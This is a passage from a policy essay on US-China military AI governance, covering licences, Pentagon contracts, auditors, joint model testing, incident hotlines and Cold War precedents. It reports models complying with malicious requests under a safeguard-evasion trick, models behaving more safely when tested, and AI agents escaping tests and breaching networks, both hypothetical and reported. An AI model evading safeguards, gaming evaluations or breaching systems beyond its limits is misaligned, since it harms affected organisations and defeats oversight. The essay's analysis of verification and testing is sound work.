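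Chinese AI law has a similar gap. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Legislators added an article on AI to that law in October 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that it belongs to a chapter on the state's general activities.

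Since April 2026 China has also required companies to have ethics committees that review AI projects in advance, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. A committee could in principle review a military project, but foreigners would be unlikely to learn its decision. The Chinese government called for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI in a November 2025 arms control paper. That is a policy aim for the armed forces and does not extend a company's own safety tests to the models it supplies to them.

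American evidence shows that a military version of a model can differ from the public one. In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the company says "refuse less" when working with classified material. Intelligence analysts have good reason to want this, since a model that declined to discuss weapons would be useless to them. But test results for the public Claude do not necessarily apply to Claude Gov, and results for a public DeepSeek model would not necessarily apply to a version that a contractor had retrained for the PLA.

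### Licences that forbid military use

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still restrict how they are used. DeepSeek's licence for the V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited all military use. A month later DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software for any purpose. Zhipu also banned military use of an early ChatGLM model but has released its recent models under the MIT licence. Alibaba uses a similarly permissive licence for many of its Qwen models. So the PLA can use most of the leading Chinese open models without breaking any licence terms.

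Meta's experience suggests keeping the bans would have made little difference. Its licence for the Llama models barred military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama into a tool for processing military intelligence. Meta said the PLA had no permission to do this, but the company had no practical way to stop researchers who already had the weights.

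Days later Meta exempted American government agencies and defence contractors, and four close allies, from the ban. It has since added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Companies such as Lockheed Martin, which Meta could have sued, probably took the ban more seriously than the PLA did. Dodge and Hochberg predict the same result for AI treaties, though Meta's licence is a weaker test of their argument than a treaty would be, because no government had agreed to enforce it.

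A company that keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own computers can watch for forbidden requests and close the accounts of customers who make them. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But a company has less of this control when an army runs the model on a classified network.

### American companies and the Pentagon

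All the leading American laboratories now accept military work, which most of them once refused. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. After thousands of employees protested against a drone project, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's findings on military use with its reviewers' overall safety grades.

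| Company | Published safety framework | Grade, July 2026 | Position on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | Accepts it, with two limits |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | Accepts it, with limits in the contract |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | Accepts it; dropped its ban on weapons work |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | Accepts it for the United States and allies |
| xAI | Yes | F | Seeks it |
| Z.ai | No | D− | Denies military links |
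| Alibaba | No | D− | Denies military links |
| DeepSeek | No | F | Has not responded to the allegations |

The grades are the judgements of seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, and cover much more than military work. Still, the American companies' frameworks and policies give outsiders standards to hold them to.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether an AI company's safety limits hold when the military is a customer. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company. It gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems,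 including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in response.

Anthropic gave up a lot to keep its promise, which is better evidence of sincerity than any published policy. But the refusal did little to restrain the American government. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks two days after Amodei's statement, and Google's Gemini followed in May. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in April despite the Pentagon's decision. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that researchers at Georgetown University criticised the confrontation because they want the Pentagon to work more closely with such laboratories.

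OpenAI's agreement also limited how the Pentagon could use its models. After public criticism, the company added language against domestic surveillance. It says that cloud-only deployment, its own safety systems and existing law will keep the models out of autonomous weapons. These limits would matter to an American worried about surveillance but much less to Beijing, because the Pentagon could still use the models for planning, intelligence and cyber operations against China.

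A company may also be unable to tell whether the army is respecting its terms. The Washington Post reported that Claude, as part of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, may have been involved in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. The strike killed at least 175 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved, and the military was still investigating in June. Amodei said he did not know how the armed forces had used the system, but that its use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. A foreign government can learn very little from a supplier's promises if the supplier does not know how the army used its system.

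The American companies have weakened other commitments without any pressure from the Pentagon. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". Pledges of this kind made the Seoul commitments stronger than the Chinese ones. But a company can publish a threshold, approach it and then rewrite the rule, and a rival monitoring it would see every step but have no breach to object to.

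### Outside auditors

An outside reviewer with access to a company's private evidence can find things that are missing from its publications. In October 2026 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

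No Chinese laboratory is known to have given an independent organisation similar access and let it publish similar criticism. The review also has limits as evidence for a foreign government. Chinese officials cannot see the withheld examples, and they may not trust an American reviewer any more than Americans trust CAICT. METR was also assessing whether Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes, but an army could do a great deal of harm with a model that followed its instructions exactly.

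Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had told the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The promise is voluntary, and the auditors will be working for the companies they audit.

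The auditors would need security clearances and the Pentagon's permission to say anything about military versions. They could then publicly answer a few narrow questions, such as whether the company's safety team tested the version it supplied to the armed forces and whether that version passed the tests that the public one had to pass. A yes or no would reveal little about operations. CAICT could answer the same questions about Alibaba if the Chinese government allowed it, but the answers would be credible only to people who already trusted CAICT.

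### Testing released models together

If a model's weights are public, a rival can download and test it without having to trust its developer or the developer's auditor. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the study. The testers were examining the model itself, so the result did not depend on how close DeepSeek was to the PLA.

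Joint tests would also bring agreement about methods. Each country could run the same questions on identical copies of a model and compare the results, which would make it hard for either to dismiss them as propaganda. In China, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new national standards group on AI safety, has suggested that countries recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, proposed shared testing tools and platforms.

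If the two sides put 300 dangerous requests to a Qwen model and it refuses them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than 1 per cent of similar requests. This is useful if the worry is that criminals or terrorists will use the public model unmodified. But the PLA could remove the refusals with some further training, and the test result would no longer apply.

The testers could strip out the model's safeguards before an army does, retrain it on suitable data, and measure how much it then helps with a cyberattack. This would give both governments a minimum estimate of what any army could do with the model, whatever Alibaba had promised. It would be a minimum because the PLA could add classified data and better tools. The methods would also show how to misuse the model, so the two sides might agree to share their scores but not their methods.

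American models are harder to include because most of the best ones are closed. Chinese testers would have to send their questions to the company's computers, and the company could secretly answer with a safer version of the model. Karvonen and colleagues' method can detect this substitution, but only if the checker has a trusted copy of the model for comparison. A third country might hold that copy and run the tests. Singapore is one candidate, since it has brought companies from several countries together to test AI systems under a common framework, according to CAICT's report.

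Safety test results may also be unreliable, because research cited in CAICT's report found that some advanced models behaved more safely when they were being tested than in ordinary use. Joint testers could make their tests look more like real work, but they could not rule out that a model had detected the test.

Joint testing also cannot cover models that a company keeps to itself or gives only to its government. *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of the security risks of Chinese AI, reports that at least seven Chinese developers release capable models with open weights, so joint testing would currently cover a large part of China's frontier. None of the seven safety promises requires these developers to keep releasing their models this way.

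## What confidence-building measures can do without verification

A government that has just discovered a foreign AI agent inside its power company's network needs to know quickly whether the break-in was an accident and how to stop it. Testing released models does not help with this, but confidence-building measures are meant to. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. They do not limit what either side can build, and they do not require inspectors.

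### What the two governments have announced

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the statement on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the American readout, which Lonergan quotes, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout includes the same point. The statement covers only the final decision, not AI that interprets radar warnings or recommends a response, although a faulty warning could mislead the person deciding.

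After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI, the Chinese government released few details. In July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) does not report what the consensus was.

The two governments published more after the White House summit in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which closely match, though the American one says the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue that would next meet "by November", while the Chinese one says they agreed to establish an AI Dialogue that would next meet "in November". Both governments promise a channel for communicating about incidents.

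Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement used "AI" throughout its passage on the dialogue, and China was still using that term in November. The name hardly matters, but the White House had announced an agreement that the Chinese text did not reflect.

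The same problem is more serious with the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
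- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who takes a minute to approve a list of a thousand targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

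China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent may have described a real conversation accurately, but he also called it one of the trip's major achievements. A rival could not hold the PLA to a promise that only an American official has described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

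The leaders' other statements in Shenzhen do not suggest that firmer limits are close. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it set no date for the talks and contained no arms control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

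### Whether the dialogue met, and who attends

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. Neither his account of the summit nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session. A caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still listed the meeting as scheduled for that month.

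The people running the talks are mostly economic officials. Bessent prepared the September agreement with Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). According to an Axios report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha, an American official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and the US Trade Representative manage most business with China.

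Neither government's announcement of the dialogue mentions the PLA or the Pentagon. The published list of the Chinese team at the earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, included the foreign ministry, a party foreign affairs office and civilian agencies for technology, industry, planning and the internet, but not the PLA. Military officers could be advising either team privately, but the Shenzhen understanding concerns decisions that officers make, and none has publicly endorsed it.

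Putting trade officials in charge has some advantages, since they meet often and He and Bessent can both reach their leaders. But it also ties the incident channel to the trade dispute. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The meeting went ahead, but an emergency channel would have to keep working after a much worse dispute.

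### How a warning can help

A government can use four kinds of measure to make an accident less dangerous:

- Notification tells the other side about an exercise in advance, or about an accident soon afterwards.
- A hotline lets it ask what happened before it responds.
- Shared terms ensure that both sides mean the same thing by words such as "serious incident".
- Rules of conduct rule out behaviour that looks like an attack, so that anyone who sees it has a reason to worry.

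How much a message helps depends on whether the sender would have sent it anyway. Suppose Washington finds a Chinese AI agent in an American network and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. Let *x* be the chance of receiving a particular response if it was an attack, and *y* the chance if it was an accident. The revised chance of an attack is

0.4*x* / (0.4*x* + 0.6*y*)

Here are some invented examples:

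| What Washington gets from Beijing | *x* | *y* | Revised chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple assurance that it was an accident | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Technical details that help stop the agent | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| No answer, on a line that usually works | 50% | 10% | 77% |
| No answer, on a line that rarely works | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The simple assurance changes nothing, because an attacker would give it too. The technical details help because Washington can test whether they stop the agent. They would help less if an attacker might sacrifice one agent to protect another. If that possibility raised *x* to 30 per cent, the revised chance would be 25 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

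An unanswered hotline call is alarming only if calls are normally answered. If China often ignores the phone, American officials cannot tell a cover-up from an empty office, which is a good reason to practise using the line. Operators on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 send each other test messages every hour, so they soon notice if it stops working.

Berkowitz reports that it is still unclear which incidents would qualify for the AI channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

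Chinese commentators have noticed the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天) that drew partly on someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team, says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly and with what information, and what follows if one of them fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would bring a voluntary measure closer to an obligation, and would require some way to detect unreported incidents.

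### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The most successful Cold War confidence-building measure concerned warships. In the 1960s American and Soviet captains shadowed each other's ships, cut across their paths and pointed guns at them. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Such a collision could have killed sailors and left each government to decide whether the other had caused it deliberately.

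The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, use agreed signals and keep out of each other's formations. It also barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each navy would normally give three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered ships or aircraft. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review complaints.

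The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit the size of either navy or where it could sail, and it had no inspectors. Serious incidents still became less common after it was signed. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones argued that it worked partly because naval officers ran it themselves, away from publicity, and because both navies wanted to avoid accidents. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended most other cooperation. Relations were already improving when the two countries signed, so the agreement was probably not the only reason incidents declined in the early years.

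The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans claimed a right of passage through Soviet waters, and the Soviet government had decided to contest it, so better signals could not have prevented the collisions.

As with the 1972 agreement, both governments have something to gain from rules, because American and Chinese laboratories have both built AI agents that could damage the other country by accident. But the 1972 agreement did not need a verification system, because the victim was usually a witness. A captain could see a gun turning towards him, photograph it and bring the picture to the annual meeting. The victim of a cyber intrusion may not notice it for months, and may never learn whether a person or an AI agent was responsible.

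A rule that people must be involved in military decisions is even less like the naval model, because the crew of a ship under attack could not tell whether an officer or a computer had chosen the ship as a target.

Horowitz and Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems that would borrow from the existing agreement on incidents at sea. They also suggested marking such systems so that others could recognize them as autonomous. Marks would suit drones and unmanned ships. Software agents could carry a digital label, but an attacker could remove it or copy another country's.

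### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have military communication channels, but China has often refused to use them in a crisis. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for hours after the collision.

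The United States and China set up a telephone line between their defence ministries in 2008, but neither side is obliged to answer it. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that when the Americans had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House.

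The most relevant case for military-civil fusion came in February 2023, when a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China's foreign ministry said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had blown off course. American officials said it belonged to a PLA surveillance programme. After an American fighter shot it down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. The Chinese defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

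Beijing had therefore answered through its diplomats, but American officials did not believe them. Days later Washington restricted exports to six Chinese organisations that it accused of supporting the PLA's balloons. American officials could also disbelieve even a true statement that a Chinese company had lost control of an AI agent if the company also supplied the PLA.

Rules of conduct have had mixed results too. In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe encounters between their ships, and they added rules for aircraft a year later. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, which suggests the PLA could fly more safely when its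 leaders wanted it to.

These rules worked less well than the naval agreement partly because the two sides want different things. American planes patrol near China's coast, but Chinese planes rarely patrol near the American mainland. Chinese officials want the flights to stop, and some compare safety rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The two sides' interests are more alike when it comes to AI accidents, but China would have less reason to help if it thought the incident channel was making American cyber operations safer to carry out.

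CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes military talks as continuing alongside the September agreement. If the AI channel is separate from those talks, it might survive when China suspends military contacts, but it would lack the people who know what the PLA is doing.

The two sides could test a channel by checking whether duty officers answer unannounced calls within an hour, at any time of day, including during a diplomatic dispute. This would be a better measure of whether the channel works than the number of meetings. They could also check whether each side reported the incidents that the other had already discovered. Reported incidents would probably increase at first, which would be a good sign.

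### When the accident starts in a company

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese cloud company and breaks into an American electricity supplier. The traffic comes from a company that also sells to the PLA, so American military analysts have to consider whether the breach was a deliberate attack. They may have only hours to decide whether to disconnect equipment or strike back at the company's network.

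Bessent's department calls He Lifeng's office. That office can question the company and the internet regulator, and it may honestly report that a civilian test went wrong. But its officials do not command the PLA, and they might not know whether an army unit was using the same agent. The Americans might therefore believe the officials are sincere without knowing whether their report is correct.

The problem also exists in the other direction. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing would know that OpenAI works for the Pentagon. The Treasury would have to ask the company, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies whether the agent was theirs. Some of the answers would be classified, and an official who could not discuss them might sound evasive to Chinese officials.

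A useful channel would therefore need both a civilian and a military contact in each country, and the civilian contact would need the authority to demand a quick yes or no from the armed forces. The message could still be false, but the sender would at least have asked the right people. China's fusion policy might help if it gave civilian officials better links to the PLA, though the 2023 balloon incident gives little sign that it has.

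So far Bessent has described the risks in civilian terms. According to a Hong Kong report, 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent listed runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, after the September talks with He. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and said that laboratories must answer for what their agents do. That rule is reasonable for companies, but it does not cover an agent that a company has handed to an army.

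A warning can also be delayed before it reaches any government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

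Australia is a close American ally and had no reason to think that the United States was attacking its health service. The two governments can speak at any time, but there was still a delay of about three months because a government can't use a hotline to share news it hasn't received. If the target had been in China, the same delay could have given China time to find the intruder itself, trace it to a Pentagon contractor and spend weeks drawing its own conclusions.

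The total delay is the time it takes for the company to notice the incident, the company to tell its own government, officials to tell the other government, and that government to act. A hotline shortens only the step between governments. To speed up the company's report, governments would have to set a legal deadline, in hours, for any incident that may have reached another country. They should also let the affected country use the hotline to ask questions, since it may notice the incident first.

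Such a law would be harder to apply to military work. In either country, a company that lost control of an agent during a classified project might need the army's permission to report it. Governments could agree to report that an agent had escaped, which systems were at risk and how to stop it, without disclosing the project's purpose.

### What the experts have proposed

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars to discuss AI and national security. Such unofficial meetings, known as "Track II", let people try out ideas without committing their governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, wrote about the early rounds in the magazine *Noema* in 2020. One idea was to put certain targets off limits to weapons that use AI.

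The group has also produced a glossary that explains AI terms as each side understands them. This matters because the Shenzhen understanding, in Bessent's words, depends on what "major" and "involved" mean, and neither word has an agreed definition. A shared glossary could show whether the two sides had made the same promise, but not whether the PLA was keeping it.

In October 2026 experts met at Brookings again to discuss practical steps for the official dialogue, China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports. Scholars from the Tsinghua side had already suggested naming emergency contacts and sharing some testing practices. Bessent said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the next talks to cover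 what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the dialogue from handling accidents towards preventing them.

Lonergan thinks people should judge the talks by whether they reduce the risk of accidental escalation, since they cannot slow AI development in either country or change who is ahead. In her view, the politics and the technology differ from those of the Cold War. China, for example, sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security.

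That difference could cause disagreement over what to report. Chinese officials might want reports of an American model that helps people evade censorship, while American officials would not accept that as an incident. A sensible starting point would be a short list of physical and technical events that both sides consider incidents, such as an agent escaping its test environment and entering a foreign network.

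### Declarations that more countries have joined

Governments have also tried to agree on wider principles for military AI. The main texts are political statements without inspections, and the two countries that matter most have moved away from them:

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
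| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was general enough for both to accept. The American declaration asked states to make sure that senior officials oversee the riskiest military AI, and that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that misbehaves. More than fifty countries endorsed it. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present joined the statement.

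A country's refusal to join a declaration is weak evidence that it rejects everything in it. In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but two months later it affirmed much the same principle with Biden. It may have objected to other parts of the text or to the forum, or it may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, where it could expect something in return.

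Officers and lawyers in the countries that endorse these declarations can still use them as a standard at home. The declarations do little for a crisis between Washington and Beijing, and none of them includes a contact for a duty officer to call.

### Whether an unverified promise gives false comfort

Critics worry that pledges and hotlines will make a government less vigilant. Dodge and Hochberg object to AI agreements because the side that takes the promise seriously may hold back while the other does not, and the same objection applies here. Governments can also use a hotline to deceive. In the autumn of 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who served as a private channel to the White House, passed on assurances that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, but American spy planes then photographed nuclear missiles there.

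The episode supports the critics' view of assurances, but it also shows how a government can protect itself. President Kennedy had a private channel and kept the spy planes flying. After the crisis, each government had good reason to distrust the other, but they still built the hotline because their messages had taken hours to arrive. They could benefit from faster communication without believing everything they read.

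The risk of false comfort depends on what a government gives up in return for the measure. Neither navy disarmed because of the 1972 agreement, so a Soviet breach could not have left the Americans defenceless. A government warned about a runaway agent can likewise use the technical details while keeping its defences up, so a false warning would waste some of its time but leave it no less protected.

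The Shenzhen understanding is riskier to rely on. An American commander might delay a response, wrongly assuming that a Chinese officer had to approve the next strike, and a Chinese commander could make the same mistake about the Pentagon. Each military should plan for the possibility that the other will let AI act alone, even while their governments encourage each other not to allow it.

Talks can also give false comfort at home if politicians treat them as a substitute for regulation or for research on verification. The dialogue could support that research by giving specialists a place to test monitoring methods together, but neither government has publicly committed to that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the incident channel more useful without inspections by publishing who answers it, which incidents qualify and whether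 the two militaries take part.
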